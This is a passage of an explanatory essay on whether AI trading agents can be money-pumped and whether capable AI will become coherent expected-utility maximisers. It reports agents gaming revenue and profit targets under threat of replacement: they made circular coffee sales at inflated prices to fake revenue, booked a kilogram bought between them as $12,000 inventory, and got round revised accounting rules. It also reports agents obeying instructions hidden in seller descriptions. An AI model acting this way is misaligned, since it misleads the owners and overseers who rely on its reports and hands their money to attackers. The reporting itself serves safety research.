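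Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, taking it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely taking the third. A seller that always replied first might therefore be able to overcharge. In the meal example, the owner still gains a dollar if the agent pays $39. Competition would do little to prevent overcharging, because the agents mostly didn't compare offers. But Bansal and colleagues measured which proposal the agents took, not how much extra the agents would have paid for the first one.

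Some sellers could take money more directly. When a seller hid instructions to the buyer's agent in its own description, GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent it all their payments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. These models are now more than a year old, but a seller who can still do this to an agent has no reason to look for its preference cycles.

### Losses that owners don't notice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for real goods that the company ran in December 2025. Each of 69 employees got an AI agent with $100 to spend. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then traded for a week without human approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

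In two parallel versions of the market, Anthropic randomly gave some people a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. Across all the versions, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. But people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model made them.

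These losses came from weak bargaining, so they don't show that anyone had a preference cycle. They do suggest that owners who overlook losing $2 or $3 on a $12 item would also overlook losing a cent. Anthropic also found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its results, but the choice of model did. If that holds more widely, giving each agent different instructions may do little to hide a weakness that all copies of a model share.

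### Coffee that travels in a circle

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates 90 days of trade in which six agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers. The firms can resell goods to anyone, return recent deliveries, and keep making new offers after a refusal. These rules provide much of what a money pump needs, including the repeated offers that can defeat an agent that plans ahead.

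The researchers weren't testing for preference cycles, but in ordinary runs no roaster they evaluated traded with or messaged its rival. Bargaining had a larger financial effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid about $4 a kilogram for unroasted coffee, while other models paid $5 to $7, and its savings came largely at the farms' expense.

Goods began to move in circles when the researchers told both roasters that they would be replaced unless they reached $20,000 in revenue within 30 days. When GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, each sold the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, with payment due in 90 days.

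| Each roaster | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Roasted coffee | 30 kg | 30 kg |
| Owed by the rival | $0 | $30,000 |
| Owed to the rival | $0 | $30,000 |
| Revenue from the swap | $0 | $30,000 |

The swap isn't a money pump, because neither roaster lost money to the other. Unlike the recruit with the contracts, neither roaster preferred the other's coffee to its own. Both wanted to record a sale and knew they would end up with as much coffee as before. The swap could have deceived only people who relied on the revenue figure.

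The same trade happened in all three runs when Kimi K3.1 Pro managed the rival firm, and in two of three with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time, once explaining that the revenue would have "no real economic substance".

When the researchers set a profit target instead, two copies of GPT-6 Astra each sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000, about 1,700 times its cost. Each booked almost $12,000 in profit and listed the kilogram it had bought as inventory worth $12,000. This swap did lose one of them real business, because it turned down orders from both retailers when roasting more coffee would have used up the expensive kilogram first.

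A third party might be able to make money from an agent with such a target, though the experiment didn't test this. Suppose a trader repeatedly offers to buy a roaster's coffee for $30,000 and sell it back for $30,100. Each time, an agent judged only on revenue books another $30,000 and its owner loses $100. The agent has no preference cycle, because its target rewards the sale itself, but the owner is in much the same position as the recruit.

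### One weakness in a million copies

A pattern that a trader finds by questioning one copy of a model may work on every customer whose agent runs on that model. Suppose it costs $1,000 to find a pattern that earns one cent per trade after all other costs, and each customer trades once a day.

| | One human shopper | A million copies of one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of finding the pattern | $1,000 | $1,000 |
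| Trader's income per day | 1 cent | $10,000 |
| Time to recover the cost | 274 years | Under two and a half hours |
| Each buyer's loss per year | $3.65 | $3.65 |

An exploiter could take $3 a month from the average inconsistent grocery shopper, and even at that rate would need 28 years to recover $1,000 from one person. A preference cycle is often unique to one person, whereas copies of a model may all have the same one.

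The example assumes a million agents trade with the same seller every day, which is far from the case. Even if one trader had received all of Stripe's estimated 92,000 orders over the weekend, one cent from each would have brought in $920, less than the cost of finding the pattern. A card payment also usually costs the seller much more than a cent to process, so the trader would have to hide the cent in the price of a larger purchase or use a cheaper payment method.

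Market concentration is more favourable to an exploiter. Muse placed 53% of agent orders on Forter's network in the last week of November, and Muse, Grok and ChatGPT together placed 90%. A weakness in one of these agents could affect a large share of agent purchases. Separate copies of an agent also don't learn from each other's losses unless someone collects the records.

### What could stop the trader

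The company that runs the agents is better placed to notice the loss than any owner. An owner is unlikely to look into a missing $3.65 a year, but the company could search a million agents' payment records and find one seller making $10,000 a day from repeated swaps. It could then correct every copy of the agent at once, which nobody can do for a million people.

Companies can deliberately change at least some of a model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained an open-weight model towards several chosen levels of risk tolerance, and its later choices between portfolios closely matched those levels. In the example, if the company took 30 days to find and remove the weakness, the trader would still make $299,000. A faster response would reduce the loss, but only an extremely fast one would make the trader's search unprofitable.

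The coffee experiment shows that supervision helps but has limits. One sentence in the instructions, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, ended the trades at inflated prices. In the runs with the profit target, changing the accounting rules to revalue each firm's stock at the end of the period cut the number of runs with an inflated swap from six out of 12 to one. But the two copies of GPT-6 Astra then began selling each other speciality coffee at the highest price the new rules allowed.

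An agent may also recognise the loop, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when it refused the coffee swap. That loop was easy to see because GPT-6 Astra had proposed both halves in one message. A money pump spread over several sellers and weeks would be harder to spot, especially for an agent that starts each session without a record of the last. Whoever builds the agent decides whether it keeps such a record. Sugiura and colleagues let their agent keep its full history, with summaries when it grew too long.

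Fixed prices would be a simpler defence. GPT-6 Astra issued over half its trading commands through a program it had written, which, among other things, accepted offers above a minimum price. If such a program sets a fixed price for each good and never buys above it or sells below it, no sequence of trades can reduce the value of its holdings at those prices. An agent could therefore express circular preferences in conversation and still be safe from exploitation when it trades through the program.

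### Which conditions are in place

| Condition | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A way to learn the agent's preferences | Met where a trader can question the same model, though the owner's instructions may change its choices |
| Preferences that last between trades | Probably met for models' more consistent choices, until the company changes the model |
| Repeated offers | Met in simulations, and likely in business purchasing if agents get recurring budgets |
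| Trades without human approval | Uncommon for consumers, and possible with some company cards |
| No memory of earlier trades | Depends on the agent's design, with no data on how many agents keep records |
| Transaction costs below the premium | Unknown, because nobody has measured what agents would pay to go round a cycle |
| Goods the agent can hand back unused | Possible in some markets, with no data on how often agents resell |

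Resale may be the hardest of these conditions for shopping agents to meet. Forter divides their orders into travel, physical goods, digital goods and food delivery. An owner who has eaten the meal or taken the flight can't trade it back, and returning a television takes days. Agents that trade shares or advertising space for a company could buy and resell the same things many times a day. The figures from Stripe and Forter cover shopping, so they don't show how common this kind of trading is.

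## Does the rarity of money pumps weaken the case that capable AI will be coherent?

The rarity of money pumps weakens the case that capable AI will be coherent in every situation, but much less so for situations it often meets. In those, an AI can waste time and money by switching between options and ending up back where it started, even if nobody is exploiting it.

### The argument and its unstated premise

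In this debate, a coherent agent is one that acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces the idea with a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails. On average the bet gains £3, since 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. An expected-utility maximiser makes the same calculation, but replaces the pounds with how much it values each outcome, and picks the option with the highest total.

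Omohundro first suggested the argument about AI, and Yudkowsky developed it. With all its premises written out, it goes like this:

1. If an agent doesn't act as an expected-utility maximiser, some series of choices would lead it to a dominated outcome.
2. Such choices come up often enough, and cost enough, to be worth guarding against.
3. Capable agents will guard against losses that are worth guarding against.
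4. So capable agents will act as expected-utility maximisers.

Short versions of the money-pump argument usually leave out the premise about how often agents encounter money pumps. They go straight from the claim that an incoherent agent could lose to the claim that capable AI will avoid losing. People who accept that capable AI will be coherent often go on to predict that it will pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

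### Losses that need no exploiter

Yudkowsky's case for coherence doesn't depend on anyone exploiting the agent. In the 2015 Arbital page *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, he argues that any strong and general process of improvement will tend to remove visibly wasteful behaviour. An agent that keeps paying for taxis round a loop may notice the waste, its programmers may notice, or its training may reward it for staying put. None of this requires anyone to care about rationality. A footnote in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* adds that the penny in a money pump can stand for wasted time, which nobody else gains.

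*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives an example that could easily happen to a shopping agent. An assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered. The gym could have set these prices without knowing anything about the assistant.

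Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence would take too much computation. For example, an AI might say that a theorem has a 40% chance of being true. When then asked how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true, it might answer 60%, because the lemma suggests a proof. These answers are inconsistent, since two statements can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Arbital therefore predicts only that people won't be able to identify large inconsistencies in advance, because a capable AI can easily find and fix any that a person can easily find.

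Yudkowsky allows an exception for inconsistencies that do no damage, since an AI might not use even a little computing power to remove them. The rarity of money pumps makes this exception more important. Even a preference cycle that could lose an AI a lot of money does no damage if nobody exploits it, so the AI could keep the cycle even though a researcher could find it with three questions.

### Four sources of pressure

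Grace identifies three ways in which possible losses could make an agent more coherent: the agent may reform itself, the process that produces it may favour coherence, or coherent agents may outcompete others. For AI, it helps to separate the training process from the people who design it.

| Source of pressure | What creates it | Do money pumps have to be common? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Wasteful behaviour gets lower scores | No, but some form of waste has to be common in training |
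| Designers | Someone notices a loss or finds one in a test | No, one possible pump can be enough |
| Competitors | Exploiters take money, or rivals waste less | Yes, unless other waste is common |
| The agent's own reflection | The agent finds the inconsistency itself | No, but the likely loss has to justify the effort |

Training can correct only losses that affect the model's scores. Suppose going in circles on a task lowers the model's score on that task by 2%. If this happens in half its tasks, its average score falls by 1%, which training may well correct. If it happens in one task in a million, the average falls by 0.000002%, which is probably too little to matter. But a model can lose by going in circles even when no trade is involved. For example, a model that keeps switching between two ways of writing a program loses time, and tasks like that are common.

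*Agency and Coherence* points out that training pushes a model towards coherence less strongly than living among scheming, coherent rivals would, though the effect adds up over enough training. Training can also remove cycles that never harmed the model. If a model learns to give every option a score and pick the highest, it can't choose in circles even among options it has never seen. This may partly explain why learning to predict real events also made a model's forecasts more consistent in the 2025 experiment that Andrews cites. But models still contradict themselves when options are hard to compare.

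Designers can test an AI with a money pump that has never occurred outside a test, by offering it a series of swaps and retraining it if it pays to end up with what it started with. But designers mainly want an AI to share their preferences, which isn't the same as wanting it to be coherent. Grace imagines an owner who won't pay $13 for a red ball, and an AI that buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be coherent and value red balls more on Tuesdays, but the owner will still want to change it.

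The rarity of money pumps most weakens the argument that competition will make capable AI coherent. Bales argues that an agent gains nothing from being immune to purely hypothetical exploitation. Many company boards decide by majority vote, so their decisions can form cycles, yet these companies survive in highly competitive markets. The cycles may do little harm, or the benefits of voting may outweigh it.

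Coherence also wouldn't protect an agent from fraud, threats or better-informed traders, so an exploiter who couldn't use a preference cycle might well exploit the agent in one of those ways instead. Bales adds that AI could differ from people here, because an adversary might get hold of its source code.

An agent that examines its own preferences could find a cycle before anyone exploited it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for this to make the agent more coherent. The agent must be able to detect the problem, see the possible loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its preferences. The realistic chance of loss must also be large enough for the agent to prioritize the problem. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance each year of losing $1,000 to a cycle has an expected loss of a tenth of a cent a year,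 so it would have little reason to spend $50 on computing to search for one.

An agent with cyclic preferences may also object to removing the cycle. Bales imagines an AI that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing its successor. It could remove the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C, but the successor would then pay to swap C for A, which the original AI would regard as paying to make things worse. Such an agent might do better to keep its preferences and refuse any swap that would complete the cycle.

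### The price of complete coherence

Bales concludes that complete immunity to exploitation probably isn't worth the effort. Developers could put that effort into something more useful, such as improving an AI's understanding of the stock market. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable for an agent with a detailed picture of the world. Greater intelligence may even make coherence harder, because an agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. Many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the standard axioms.

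An agent surrounded by adversaries would have a reason to remove every inconsistency in its preferences, because they could exploit any they found. Losses that occur without an adversary give it a reason to remove only the inconsistencies that ordinary events trigger, such as an assistant's habit of accepting upgrades and discounts one at a time. The rarity of adversaries therefore counts against the prediction that AI will maximise expected utility in all possible situations.

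Bales suggests a weaker prediction, that AI will move closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that it is likely to meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This fits the evidence on money pumps much better. It also means an AI could become more coherent in some areas if its surroundings changed, for example if it began trading all day with agents that looked for its weaknesses.

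### Gaps instead of cycles

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to the argument's first premise in a way that would stand even if money pumps were everywhere. Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated outcomes. The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but not that an agent that violates them will lose anything. The complete class theorem does connect dominated choices with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are transitive and complete.

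Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, and still prefer neither if the egg came with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference because someone indifferent between two pots of $10 would choose whichever pot got an extra dollar.

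A trader could try to exploit the gap in two steps:

- The agent has the egg and a dollar, and the trader offers the album in exchange for both.
- The trader then offers the egg back, without the dollar, in exchange for the album.

The agent has no preference about either swap, so it might accept both and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, it refuses to swap the album for the egg alone. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

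The same rule would be harder to follow for the recruit in the dean's office, who would have to refuse to buy back the full professorship despite preferring it to the associate post. Unlike Thornley's agent, an agent with a preference cycle sometimes has to act against a preference to avoid a loss.

Thornley describes "the relevant situations may not arise" as a different objection from his own. People who make this rarity objection accept that the agent would lose if it received the right offers, but doubt that it will receive them. Thornley's agent could receive such offers repeatedly and lose nothing. More trade between AI agents would therefore weaken the rarity objection without affecting Thornley's. If an agent forgot which options it had turned down, that would weaken Thornley's objection but not the rarity objection, because the agent couldn't follow his rule but might still never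 meet an exploiter.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied with a short theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap and nobody can money-pump it. If it would pay to move from A to B and from B to C, it must demand payment to move from C back to A. Otherwise, a trader could take it round the loop at a profit. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it doesn't rule out preferential gaps, only cycles, so it doesn't show that the agent must maximise expected utility. Shah thinks people who summarised the theorems without stating every assumption made no serious mistake.

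Another reply is that the gaps in the agent's preferences will gradually close. Once it has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album, it has to treat the album as at least as good as the egg alone. After many such choices, it may behave as if it had chosen a complete ranking at random. How far this goes depends on how many relevant trades it meets, so an agent that rarely had to choose between eggs and albums could keep its gap for a long time.

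Thornley hopes developers can use preferential gaps to build AI systems that let people shut them down. This plan would be much less promising if coherence pressures closed the gaps during training.

### Other ways round the axioms

Continuity, the fourth axiom, is in dispute as well as completeness. Gustafsson offers money pumps for agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but not for those that violate continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk. Paying the same amount for both may be strange, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent reduces its risk each time.

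*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that agents can violate independence without being open to money pumps. For example, the lottery-ticket holder who pays to change the prize before the draw could avoid paying to change it back by sticking to a plan made at the start, even if that plan no longer looks best. As with Thornley's rule, the agent keeps its preferences but changes how it acts on them.

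Philosophers are still finding new money pumps. Elga and Gustafsson's *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (2026) argues that, under very general conditions, an agent is exploitable if it especially dislikes or likes bets with unknown odds. A new pump supports the claim that incoherent agents could be exploited, but it isn't evidence that they often will be.

### How much would coherence tell us?

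Shah also doubts that we could predict much about an AI's behaviour from knowing it is coherent, because any behaviour can maximise some utility function. An agent that pays to cycle through the same options may want each one at a different time, like the traveller who spends weekends at the coast. Even a creature twitching on the ground could be maximising expected utility if it values exactly those twitches.

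This objection applies however common money pumps are. A useful prediction requires knowing what kinds of things the AI cares about. One common answer is that developers score AI systems on results, such as whether a program works, and that this training would penalise a system that wasted effort to enjoy a particular sequence of twitches. Shah accepts that there are plausible arguments for expecting AI to pursue goals, but says they need premises like this one and can't rest on coherence alone.

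Grace replies that coherence can change which behaviour is likely without ruling any out. One couple may be sitting in a parked car enjoying the rest, while another sits in a parked car arguing about whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are still, but the second is more likely to move once the argument ends. Similarly, an observer could call the gym assistant's purchases coherent by supposing that it enjoys accepting offers, but if it actually wants to save its owner money, it still has a reason to change.

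Grace expects this kind of reform to leave an agent with much the same aims but less internal conflict. An agent that will trade anything from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about 12 rather than develop an unrelated desire. It would then pursue its aims with less waste, much as a company gets more done under one chief executive than under three who keep reversing each other. Grace therefore thinks that pressure towards coherence is also pressure towards pursuing goals, and adds at least slightly to the risk from AI.

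Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Humans still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests that the pressure can be weak. But Grace cautions against applying this directly to AI, since well-designed computers have quickly learned abilities that took humans far longer to develop.
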